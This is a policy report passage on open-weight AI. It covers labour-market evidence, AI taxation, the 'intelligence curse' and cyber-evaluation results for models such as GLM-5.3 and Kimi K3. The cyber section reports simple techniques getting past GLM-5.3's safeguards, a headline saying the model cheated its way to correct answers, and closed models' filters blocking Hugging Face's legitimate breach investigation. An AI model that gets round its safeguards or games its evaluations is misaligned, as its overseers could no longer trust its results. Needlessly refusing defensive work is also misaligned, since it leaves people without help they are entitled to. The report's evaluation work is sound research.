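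The Chinese study *AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Fang, Lin and Liu, 2026) used 1.6 million job adverts to link wages with local demand for AI skills. Its results can show who benefits where AI companies are hiring, but not which jobs AI has replaced.

Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, but none of these studies separates employers that use open models from those that use closed ones.

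### Why the studies disagree about the cause

Researchers can agree that occupations exposed to AI have done worse and still disagree about why, because these occupations have other things in common. They tend to be office jobs that employ many graduates, and people can often do them from home. Anything else that hurt such jobs after 2022 could look like an effect of AI.

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and made it more expensive for companies to expand. Many companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and needed fewer new people afterwards. If people can do a job from home, an employer may be able to outsource it to a cheaper country. A 2022 change in US tax law made software development more expensive by ending the immediate deduction of research costs.

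Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The table shows how much less employment grew for people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. It covers firms that ADP has observed since 2018, so the starting figure differs slightly from the 19% above.

| Factor taken into account | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
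| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 |
| How often adverts offer remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote-work adverts and degrees together | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference, partly because the jobs most sensitive to them, such as those in construction, have little exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

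Outsourcing is unlikely to be the whole explanation either, because the gap also appears among jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The effect of remote work is less settled. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job adverts, and found that remote work explained much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as possible with payroll data and still found a link with AI.

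Adjusting for education halves the gap, but this is hard to interpret. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. Or AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring to a job, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. Adjusting for all three factors leaves a gap of 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

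The pandemic boom explains some of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level. If companies had only been correcting their pandemic hiring, the decline should have stopped around the end of 2022.

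AI therefore seems likely to be part of the cause, especially because the decline continued after interest rates peaked and was greatest where people use AI to automate tasks. The evidence doesn't show how much of the decline is due to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't present their results as causal estimates.

### How much could come from open models

Open models probably had little direct effect on the early shortfall in young people's employment, because businesses weren't using them much. The shortfall had already reached 15% by July 2025. Around that time, closed models still processed about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to Nagle and Yue, even though open models were far cheaper.

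As a rough calculation, suppose AI caused the entire shortfall and each model's effect on jobs matched its share of tokens. Open models would then account for:

15 points × 20% = 3 points

The true figure could be higher or lower. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI traffic, and open models probably had a smaller share elsewhere. But its records leave out companies that run private copies of open models. A token also doesn't represent a fixed amount of human work.

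Usage has changed a lot since then. The table combines Borri and colleagues' monthly totals for OpenRouter with Taboga's estimates of the share that went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Tokens processed on OpenRouter | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models from the four companies | 19 trillion | 57 trillion |
| All other models | 12 trillion | 191 trillion |
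| Total | 31 trillion | 248 trillion |

Use of the other models grew about 16-fold in six months. This group includes some closed models from smaller companies, so it isn't an exact measure of open models. Still, open models could affect employment far more from now on than they did up to June 2026, when the payroll data end.

Usage figures also don't measure the effect of open models on the price of closed ones. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $0.55 per million tokens of input and $2.19 per million of output. Taboga compares this with $15 and $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, about 27 times as much. If competition from R1 led closed providers to cut their prices, some employers may have automated work because of R1 without ever using it.

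But the heavy users of freelancers in Stevens's study were already saving a lot with closed models, so many would probably have cut their freelance spending anyway.

Borri and colleagues come closest to comparing open-weight and closed models directly. They measured companies' exposure to each kind of agent separately and found that most of the relationship between exposure and changes in job adverts came from closed agents. Exposure to open-weight agents predicted little of the change.

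This is weak evidence that closed models mattered more. Investors may not have known which companies open models would affect. Some of the growth in open-model use also came from customers switching from closed models, which changes who gets paid for the AI but not necessarily how much work people do.

No known study isolates the effect of an open release on employment. Borri and colleagues studied the release of a closed product, and the other studies compare occupations or firms without distinguishing between the models that workers or firms use.

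### How to test the effect of an open release

Comparing employment before and after a model's release wouldn't isolate the release's effect, because too much else also changes. Even share prices are hard to interpret over a few days. Taboga notes that both R1 and Kimi K3 came out during earnings season, and that K3's release also coincided with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Employment responds over months, which leaves more time for other events to affect it.

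A better test would look for firms that gained something from published weights that closed models couldn't offer. Hospitals and banks with strict rules about their records may need a model they can run themselves, whereas firms with looser rules could already use a closed one. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a release that substantially changed what firms could do. R1 is a good candidate because it came close to the best closed models at a much lower price.
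2. Before the release date, classify firms by how strict their data rules are, and occupations by their exposure to AI. Borri and colleagues similarly fixed their exposure measure three days before Claude Code 2.0 came out, so that the market's response couldn't affect it.
3. Compare how hiring changed in exposed and less exposed occupations at both kinds of firm.
4. Use cloud bills or surveys to check that the firms with strict rules actually began using the open model.
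5. Repeat the test for earlier dates without a release, when it should find no effect.

The invented figures below show hiring six months after a release, with the level before it set at 100.

| | Strict data rules | Looser data rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 88 | 92 | −4 |
| Less exposed occupations | 97 | 98 | −1 |

Hiring in less exposed occupations fell by one point more at the firms with strict rules, perhaps because hospitals had their budgets cut. Subtracting that from the four-point difference in exposed occupations leaves the estimated effect of the release:

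−4 − (−1) = −3 points

The estimate is valid only if these differences would have stayed the same without the release. Researchers can check whether the differences were stable in earlier months, but can't prove they would have stayed stable.

An occupation's exposure to AI doesn't by itself show whether AI replaces workers or helps them. In *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank study of ChatGPT's release, Liu, Wang and Yu therefore group occupations by how easily AI could substitute for people. A study of an open model's release could do the same.

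The test would still miss any effect that works through lower prices for closed models, because the firms with looser rules would benefit from those too. To measure that effect, researchers could compare the tasks where model prices matter most with other exposed tasks. Prices matter most for tasks that use a lot of computation and are easy to check. Researchers could also compare R1 with Kimi K3, which launched at prices much closer to those of closed models. If price is what matters, R1 should have had the larger effect.

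The main practical obstacle is that no dataset contains all the necessary information. ADP's records cover millions of employees, but the firms are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match them with data on AI use. Ramp's records show what each firm buys, but Stevens had no payroll records and counted only two AI providers. Researchers would need to link payrolls to AI spending at the same firms, include the companies that host open models, and find out which firms run models on their own machines.

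## Public revenue and political stability if paid work shrinks

When a company replaces an employee with AI, the government loses the tax on their wages and may have to pay them benefits. It gains some tax on the company's higher profits and on any growth that AI brings. The effect on the budget depends on how these amounts compare, and on whether the government can find the new income and tax it.

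### How much governments rely on wages

In the official US accounts, employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, but taxes on labour provide a much larger share of federal revenue. According to the Congressional Budget Office, individual income taxes brought in 49% of federal revenue in fiscal year 2024, payroll taxes 35% and the corporate income tax 11%. Because some income tax falls on investments, *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) puts the share of revenue that comes from labour at about three-quarters.

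Income from capital is taxed less than income from work. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that the US federal government would collect about 15% of any extra capital income that AI brings to the richest fifth of households, compared with the average of 25.9% those households pay on all their income. The economists average a 10% rate on new investments that only just cover their cost of funding with a 28% rate on existing assets and unusually high profits. This gives 19%, which they lower to 15% to allow for tax evasion. On $100 billion of extra income, the difference between 15% and 25.9% is about $11 billion in tax.

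Some of the gains may also go abroad. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position* that multinational companies can move ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. A country that uses AI but doesn't make it could then lose wage taxes without gaining much profit to tax.

Open weights let a country tax some of the money that would otherwise go to foreign AI developers. A Greek firm that runs a downloaded model pays no usage fees to a foreign developer, so it keeps more of the savings from automation, which Greece can tax. The firm still has to buy or rent imported chips.

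### Whether growth would make up the difference

Dynan and colleagues calculated how AI might affect US federal debt over 30 years if Congress kept its current policies. The debt is now about 101% of GDP, and the official projection for 2056 is 175%. The table shows how faster productivity growth would change the 2056 figure.

| Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years (% of GDP) |
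|---|---|---|
| None | – | 175 |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to current income | 136 |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from both work and capital | 81 |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from capital only | 126 |

In the last row's scenario, unemployment also rises by 2 percentage points and 4% of the working-age population leaves the labour force. Even then, debt ends up lower than it would without the extra growth. This is a serious objection to the claim that displacement must cause a fiscal crisis.

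But the improvement comes mostly from spending on programmes that grows more slowly than the economy. In the case where everyone gains, the debt falls by 39 points relative to the projection, with 30 points coming from this slower spending growth and only 2 from higher revenue. Pensions already in payment, for example, rise with prices rather than with national income. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept this for three decades, since Congress has usually kept most kinds of spending stable as a share of GDP. Their estimate for the capital-only case also leaves out the tax lost when displaced workers' former wages turn into profits.

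New support could cost far more than any of these effects. Paying every American $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as the government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

The budget would also look very different if AI took over most work, rather than displacing a few per cent of workers. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, two economists who study this possibility, derived a ceiling on what a government can raise from wages, which Irwin and colleagues reproduce:

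maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people cut back on taxable work when taxes rise. With ε at 0.5, the most a tax on wages can raise, however high the rate, is 46% of GDP when α is 40%, 18% when α is 80%, and 5% when α is 95%.

### Who pays when a firm runs its own copy

Governments could tax AI in several ways to replace the lost revenue. Many proposals rely on AI companies to pay or collect the tax, but a firm can download an open-weight model and run it without going through an AI company.

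| What the government taxes | Who pays for a hosted model | Who pays when a firm runs a downloaded model on its own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The provider, which may pass on the cost | Nobody, unless the law names the firm using the model |
| Computing hardware or its electricity | The data-centre owner | The firm, if its site is large enough to count |
| Profits | The provider, where it reports its profits, and the firm on what it saves | The firm |
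| Capital gains or wealth | Shareholders of the provider and the firm | Shareholders of the firm |
| Consumption | The final customer | The final customer |

A token tax is a surcharge on the text that a model processes. Representative Greg Casar argues in The American Prospect that it is practical because AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check these counts against their own logs. If that failed, officials would charge a standard amount based on average use. Auditors would examine the model's internal workings only as a last resort.

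A firm with its own machines has no cloud company to check its figures, and Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem for their scheme. They suggest chip registries and checks built into hardware, but secure meters for chips are still years away. A firm that instead runs an open model on rented cloud machines still leaves records with the cloud company.

Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, tries to deal with open models directly. AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was more, and these rates would increase if unemployment rose above 5% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). For open-weight models, the company deploying the model would pay, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to a summary from Casar's office.

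That condition will be hard to apply. The employment data suggest that firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed staff, and a firm can easily say it never planned to hire. The tax also depends on the tokens' fair market value, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. A firm that runs its own model doesn't sell its tokens, so officials would have to estimate a price, perhaps from what commercial hosts charge for the same model.

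### How a token tax could encourage self-hosting

Suppose a firm uses 10 billion tokens a month from an open model. A host charges $2 per million tokens, or $20,000 a month. Running the same model on the firm's own machines would cost $21,000, including staff. These invented prices illustrate a case where the two options cost nearly the same.

| Monthly cost | No tax | 10% tax on hosted tokens only | 10% tax on all tokens |
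|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | $20,000 | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| Own machines | $21,000 | $21,000 | $23,000 |

Without a tax, the firm uses the host. If the government taxes only hosted tokens, the firm saves $1,000 a month by switching to its own machines. The government then collects nothing, and the firm spends $1,000 a month more than it did before the tax. Charging the firm 10% of the tokens' market value wherever it runs the model removes the reason to switch, but only if officials can find out how many tokens the firm uses.

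In this example, any tax above 5% makes self-hosting cheaper, so the 2% rate in Casar's bill would not be enough to justify switching. Most firms are even further from switching, because self-hosting saves money only for heavy users. But heavy users would also owe the most token tax, so losing a few of them could cost a lot of revenue.

### Taxes that are harder to avoid

Taxing hardware avoids the need to count tokens, because every model runs on chips. But lawmakers often exempt small sites. Thomson Reuters describes another bill, H.R. 10102, that would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. A server with eight advanced chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a firm could run dozens of them without paying the tax. Even if the tax applied, it would add only about $72 a month per server.

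Irwin and colleagues also object that a tax on computation would halve if a developer found a way to generate the same 1,000 tokens with half as many operations, even though the model would replace just as much human work.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, object to taxing hardware for a different reason, which is that it discourages productive investment. They would keep such taxes mainly for a distant future in which AI systems own and consume much of what the economy produces. Until then, they prefer to tax consumption. A steady consumption tax works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. At a rate of 25%, someone with $100 can buy $80 of goods and pays $20 in tax, whether the $100 came from a job or from shares. The government can therefore tax the owners of AI when they spend their gains, without discouraging investment.

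For the same reason, Korinek and Lockwood would apply token taxes only to final, non-business use. If a law firm drafts a will with AI, the client pays tax on the legal fee, but nobody pays tax on the tokens. The tax is the same whether the firm rented a closed model or downloaded an open one. This design handles open weights best, because it misses only the few people who run models at home for their own use.

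Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a way to stop the tax system from favouring machines over people, but they exempt business use, which is where machines replace people. The tax therefore does nothing to discourage firms from replacing staff. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that taxing labour-replacing technology could steer developers towards tools that help workers. A government that wants this effect has to tax business use, and then it has to deal with self-hosting.

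Consumption taxes have drawbacks too. They fall more heavily on poorer households, which spend a larger share of their income, unless the government exempts some spending or refunds the tax. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, a critic named Bray makes this complaint about special taxes on AI, which he expects to hurt innovation and raise consumer prices. He would rather extend existing value-added taxes to digital services they don't yet cover.

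Taxes on profits and capital reach a firm that runs its own model, because its savings show up as profits. But Ramzanali notes that three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, currently pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. Higher rates would raise more from other taxpayers, but Dynan and colleagues warn that they would also reduce investment and push some capital abroad unless countries acted together.

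Economists generally prefer to tax rents, the profits beyond what was needed to attract an investment, because taxing them doesn't discourage investment. Open models push prices down, which leaves AI developers with less of this extra profit. If open models are strong, a windfall tax on AI developers would therefore raise less, while a broad consumption tax would lose little revenue.

### What openness changes in Anthropic's proposals

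Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals for the United States to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would give Americans investment accounts and insure part of their wages if they lost a job and took a lower-paid one. At about 10%, Anthropic would support extending unemployment benefits and introducing rules to slow displacement. If unemployment exceeded all historical peaks, the country would need new revenue. Anthropic lists taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use as candidates but doesn't yet endorse any. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went a little further and suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

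The choice between these taxes affects Anthropic's business. A levy on AI companies' revenue would make Claude more expensive but would not affect a firm that runs its own copy of Kimi K3, while a consumption tax would treat Claude's customers and that firm alike.

Open weights also limit how a government could slow displacement. Anthropic says rules to slow it must apply to everyone, because a company that held back alone would lose business to its rivals. Rules for AI providers can't cover everyone once employers have their own copies of a model, so the government would have to regulate the employers.

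Wage insurance and retraining depend much less on openness, because officials need to know that someone lost a job but don't need to know which model now does the work. Openness matters mainly for how the government pays for these programmes.

The success of shared ownership depends heavily on whose shares people receive. Osmonbekov describes a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans part of those companies. If open models drive down the price of AI, those shares could be worth much less than expected, while chip makers and the businesses that use AI keep more of the gains. Dynan and colleagues consider giving each person shares in a fund that covers the whole US stock market. That seems safer when nobody knows who will profit from AI, though it would still leave out foreign and privately held companies.

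### The intelligence curse

Taxes can replace lost revenue only if a government wants to spend it on people who no longer work. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine question this in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays that compares AI to oil. In some countries with large oil revenues, rulers have neglected schools and suppressed opposition because their income didn't depend on a productive population. Drago and Laine fear that AI could have this effect everywhere:

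1. AI becomes able to do most work better and more cheaply than people.
2. Companies and governments come to earn their income from AI instead of from people's work.
3. They lose their main reason to invest in people's education, health and freedom.
4. People can't force them to, because strikes and other ways of withholding work no longer hurt anyone.

Their remedies are to prevent AI catastrophes without concentrating control, to spread AI widely so that ordinary people keep some economic power, and to strengthen democratic institutions. Open models are one way to spread AI.

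The evidence so far doesn't establish that AI will replace most work. Even the harshest scenario of Dynan and colleagues removes only about 6% of workers, and the government would still depend heavily on those who remained. The curse would require a much larger change than any in these budget projections.

If that change did come, the government's income would probably shift as Drago and Laine expect. Taxing the spending of people who lived on public payments would only return some of the government's own money, so the government would not depend on their spending for net revenue. That revenue would come from the owners of capital.

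The claim that governments would then stop caring about people is harder to defend. Governments already spend heavily on retired people. In a democracy, retired people vote, and so would people whom AI had replaced. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in US battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. But Dynan and colleagues attribute the political strength of American pensions partly to the belief that people earned them by working. People who had never had a job might get less sympathy.

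Oil states don't all follow the pattern either. Irwin and colleagues, who make a similar argument, write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is badly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. Their governments have shared a good deal of the oil money while keeping political power. This suggests that a state with little need for workers may still pay them but not let them choose who governs.

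Norway has large oil revenues and remains one of the world's most stable democracies. It had democratic institutions long before it found oil in 1969, and it saves much of the income in a public fund. Drago and Laine accept Norway as an exception and credit its institutions. This makes their conclusion less bleak, since many countries that lead in AI or use it heavily are already democracies.

Political scientists disagree about how strong the oil curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over up to two centuries and found that oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the money from AI, most of which now goes to private companies. A public fund that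 owned much of the industry could share the gains, but it could also give a government the kind of independent income that made oil harmful to democracy.

The comparison with oil may understate the danger, because oil-rich rulers still need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. If AI replaced them as well as other workers, it would remove a check that even the harshest oil states have faced.

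Spreading open models would help most while people still add something to what AI can do. A lawyer or shopkeeper with a capable model can compete with larger firms and doesn't depend on one provider. But if AI could do all of the work, a free model would bring its user little income, because everyone else would have it too, and the money would go to whoever owned the chips. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, whom Dynan and colleagues quote, conclude that only redistributing capital would keep power widely shared. Open models can support that aim by weakening monopolies, but they can't replace redistribution.

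Timing may matter more than the choice of remedy. Dynan and colleagues point out that if the gains go mainly to wealthy owners, waiting for proof could let those owners become strong enough to block reform. They suggest laws that take effect automatically. For example, the government would start buying stock once capital's share of income passes a set level.

### Whether governments treat job loss as a security matter

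In the United States, officials and lawmakers have mostly treated job loss as an economic problem. According to Congress's records, Casar's bill went to the House committees that handle education and the workforce and taxation, rather than to those that handle defence or intelligence.

When American policymakers do connect AI, work and security, they often argue for faster adoption. Tawil reports that some of them see spreading AI through the economy as a national security need because China is doing the same. *AI and the Future of Work*, from SCSP, a non-profit that works on technology and national security, takes a similar view. It presents the preliminary findings of a task force led by two senators, SCSP's president and a co-founder of Nvidia, which is SCSP's partner in the project and sells the chips that wider adoption would require. The task force calls making full use of AI a "strategic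 imperative" and warns that countries that fail to adopt it could lose their competitive advantage. It discusses the decline in entry-level jobs as a matter of training and careers.

Chinese authorities have linked employment more closely to security. A national cybersecurity standards committee listed job-market disruption among AI's risks in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025). The Chinese word in the title, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so the listing doesn't show that the security services regard unemployment as a threat. The State Council, China's cabinet, told officials in its 2025 "AI Plus" plan to assess the risks to employment and favour uses of AI that create jobs. The plan also aims to spread AI through most of the economy within a few years.

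Neither government has much direct evidence that job loss from AI causes unrest. Tawil's warning that mass displacement could be destabilising is a forecast, and the losses measured so far are small and fall mainly on young people looking for their first jobs. When researchers asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a future in which robots did almost every job, 67% thought it would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. Asked how people should then get an income, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% a universal cash payment, according to Dynan and colleagues. A government that fully replaced lost wages might therefore still face discontent over the lost work.

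## What published weights add to cyber, biological and military threats

AI may take years to displace workers, but a published model can give many people a dangerous ability on the day of its release. The added danger depends on what attackers could already do and on how defenders use the same model. The evidence is strongest for hacking and much weaker for biology and military use.

The threat comes from open weights rather than from decentralised training, because companies still train the most capable open-weight models centrally.

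### What a developer gives up by publishing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open and closed models in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw it.

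Published weights also deprive investigators of a source of evidence. After an attack that used a hosted model, the provider can search its logs for the account responsible, but if the attackers ran a private copy, nobody outside their group has such records.

Tests of recent open models suggest that their built-in safeguards do little. The Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, but the security company Irregular found much the same. It gave GLM-5.3 a series of hacking tasks and the model refused none of them, according to Pogorelec (2026),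 in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

### Marginal risk

Weak safeguards don't by themselves show that a release makes the world more dangerous, because attackers have other tools. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals break into 20 companies a year with existing tools. A new open model would raise that to 30, but defenders use the same model to find and repair weaknesses, which lowers the number to 24. The release then adds four break-ins a year, even if criminals use the new model in all 24. If another developer would have published an equally good model six months later, this release adds only two break-ins in total.

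These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones precisely, but the calculation shows what evidence to look for. Finding that a model can do something harmful, or even that a criminal used it, doesn't show that publishing its weights added to the threat. That also requires a comparison with hosted models, which some criminals misuse despite the safeguards.

The calculation can understate the combined effect when developers publish one model after another. If ten releases each add four break-ins, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though together they add 40. A developer deciding whether to publish one model can reasonably compare it with the models already available, but a government setting policy for all open models has to compare a world with such releases to a world without them.

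### How far open models trail on hacking

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest typically required more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from four months earlier.

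For the second kind, AISI built simulated computer networks. One of these, The Last Ones, represents a company with about 20 machines. A successful attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also have no staff or software trying to stop the attack.

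AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. An open model could therefore, at least occasionally, take over a small, badly defended network by itself if someone gave it a way in.

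The lag can also be expressed as a difference in ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can do reliably, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models for hacking was doubling every 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains. If open models follow the same path later, a lag of four to seven months means that closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

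2^(4 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.8 to 2^(7 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.8

An attacker may be able to make up part of that difference by spending more. Lyptus Research measured time horizons on 291 tasks and found that the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token limit rose from two million to ten million, according to The Decoder. Open models might not gain as much, but they are cheap to run. AISI estimated that a full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

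Open models can become harmful even if their lag behind closed models stays constant. If closed models can do eight-hour tasks and open ones can do four-hour tasks, the open ones will reach eight hours after one more doubling. The damage an attacker can do to a hospital with an open model depends on that model's absolute capability, however far ahead closed models are by then.

### The jump with GLM-5.3

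In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits without human help. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to make the software do what an attacker wants. Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend in hacking ability. AISI warned in July that its estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones couldn't be used to predict whether open models would make the same jump.

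GLM-5.3 came out a month later and repeated at least part of it. In its assessment of 17 September, CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues described its ability to build complete exploits as similar in kind to that of Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) in Anthropic's tests, and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The gap is small enough to be chance.

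Several institutes used a public test called ExploitBench, which makes their results easier to compare. It consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the program run any instructions. In July, K3 didn't achieve this on any of the flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

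Japan's AI Safety Institute ran GLM-5.3 through the same test, and 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) gives the results:

| Model | Average score (out of 16) | Flaws on which it reached the most serious level |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 3.37 | 0 |

The most serious level includes arbitrary code execution and taking control of which instruction the program runs next. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven flaws. CAISI measured a higher average for the same model, about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts at each flaw, while the Japanese testers normally allowed one. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 flaws cost the Japanese testers an estimated $679.

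The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion because of a fault in its testing software. In its first run, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61, well below the older GLM-5.2, and on 32 of the 41 flaws the model had submitted nothing for scoring. After the testers corrected how their software passed information to the model, the score rose to 8.34. A low score can therefore reflect a poor test, and attackers can keep adjusting their own set-up until it works.

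High scores can be misleading too. The test runs V8 alone, but an attacker on a real browser must get through further barriers. The flaws are also public, so GLM-5.3 may have seen descriptions of them during training. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. About 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined showed strong signs that the model had drawn on code it remembered. These tests therefore show little about whether GLM-5.3 can find unknown flaws.

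Irregular also ran 13 scenarios, based on real incidents, that each required a chain of connected steps. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. Closed models began to make similar progress in December 2025 with GPT-5.2.

The estimates of the lag differ partly because they measure different skills. The last two rows below use the results just described to compare release dates.

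| Source of the estimate | Open models tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 5 |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Several | 5.7 |
| Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Anthropic, building exploits | GLM-5.3 | 4 to 5 |
| Irregular, multistage attacks | GLM-5.3 | About 8 |

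Barry's figure would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's test puts it close to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up more in building exploits than in planning and carrying out a long attack.

GLM-5.3 clearly added to what earlier open models could do. K3, whose weights had been public for only about a month, couldn't produce the most serious kind of exploit in the July test. GLM-5.3 differs from closed models less in what it can do than in who can use it and whether anyone monitors them.

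### What attackers have done so far

Greater ability does not necessarily lead to more damage. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argues that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights were published. Lambert sees this as a reason not to ban open models.

The absence of known attacks is some evidence against the most dire warnings, but a month is a short time. Victims often discover a break-in late, and when someone runs a private copy of a model, no provider has logs that could connect it to a crime. Attackers have used open models. The Japanese institute mentions a reported case in which they installed one on hijacked cloud computers, so they didn't need their own chips.

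By November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was reporting a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Some attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, and others used hosted models through illicitly resold access. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new types of attack, and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

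This suggests a moderate marginal risk. Attackers who can buy stolen access to a hosted model don't need open weights, although a provider can shut down a resold account but not a private copy of a model. The agency's reassurance also applies to the chance that each attack succeeds, not to the total number of successful attacks. If good practice stops 99 attacks in 100, a tenfold increase in attempts still means ten times as many successful ones. Many organisations also don't follow good practice.

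By the same test, the breaches at South Korean banks in autumn 2026 count as marginal harm from open weights only to the extent that the attackers relied on an open model and couldn't have done as much with a hosted model or older tools.

### What defenders gain, and how much time they have

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's argument that an open world needs an "open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs with a GLM model.

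Open-weight models sometimes help defenders with work that closed models refuse to do. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after the safeguards on American models blocked its requests. Automatic filters can fail to distinguish requests to investigate an attack from requests to plan one.

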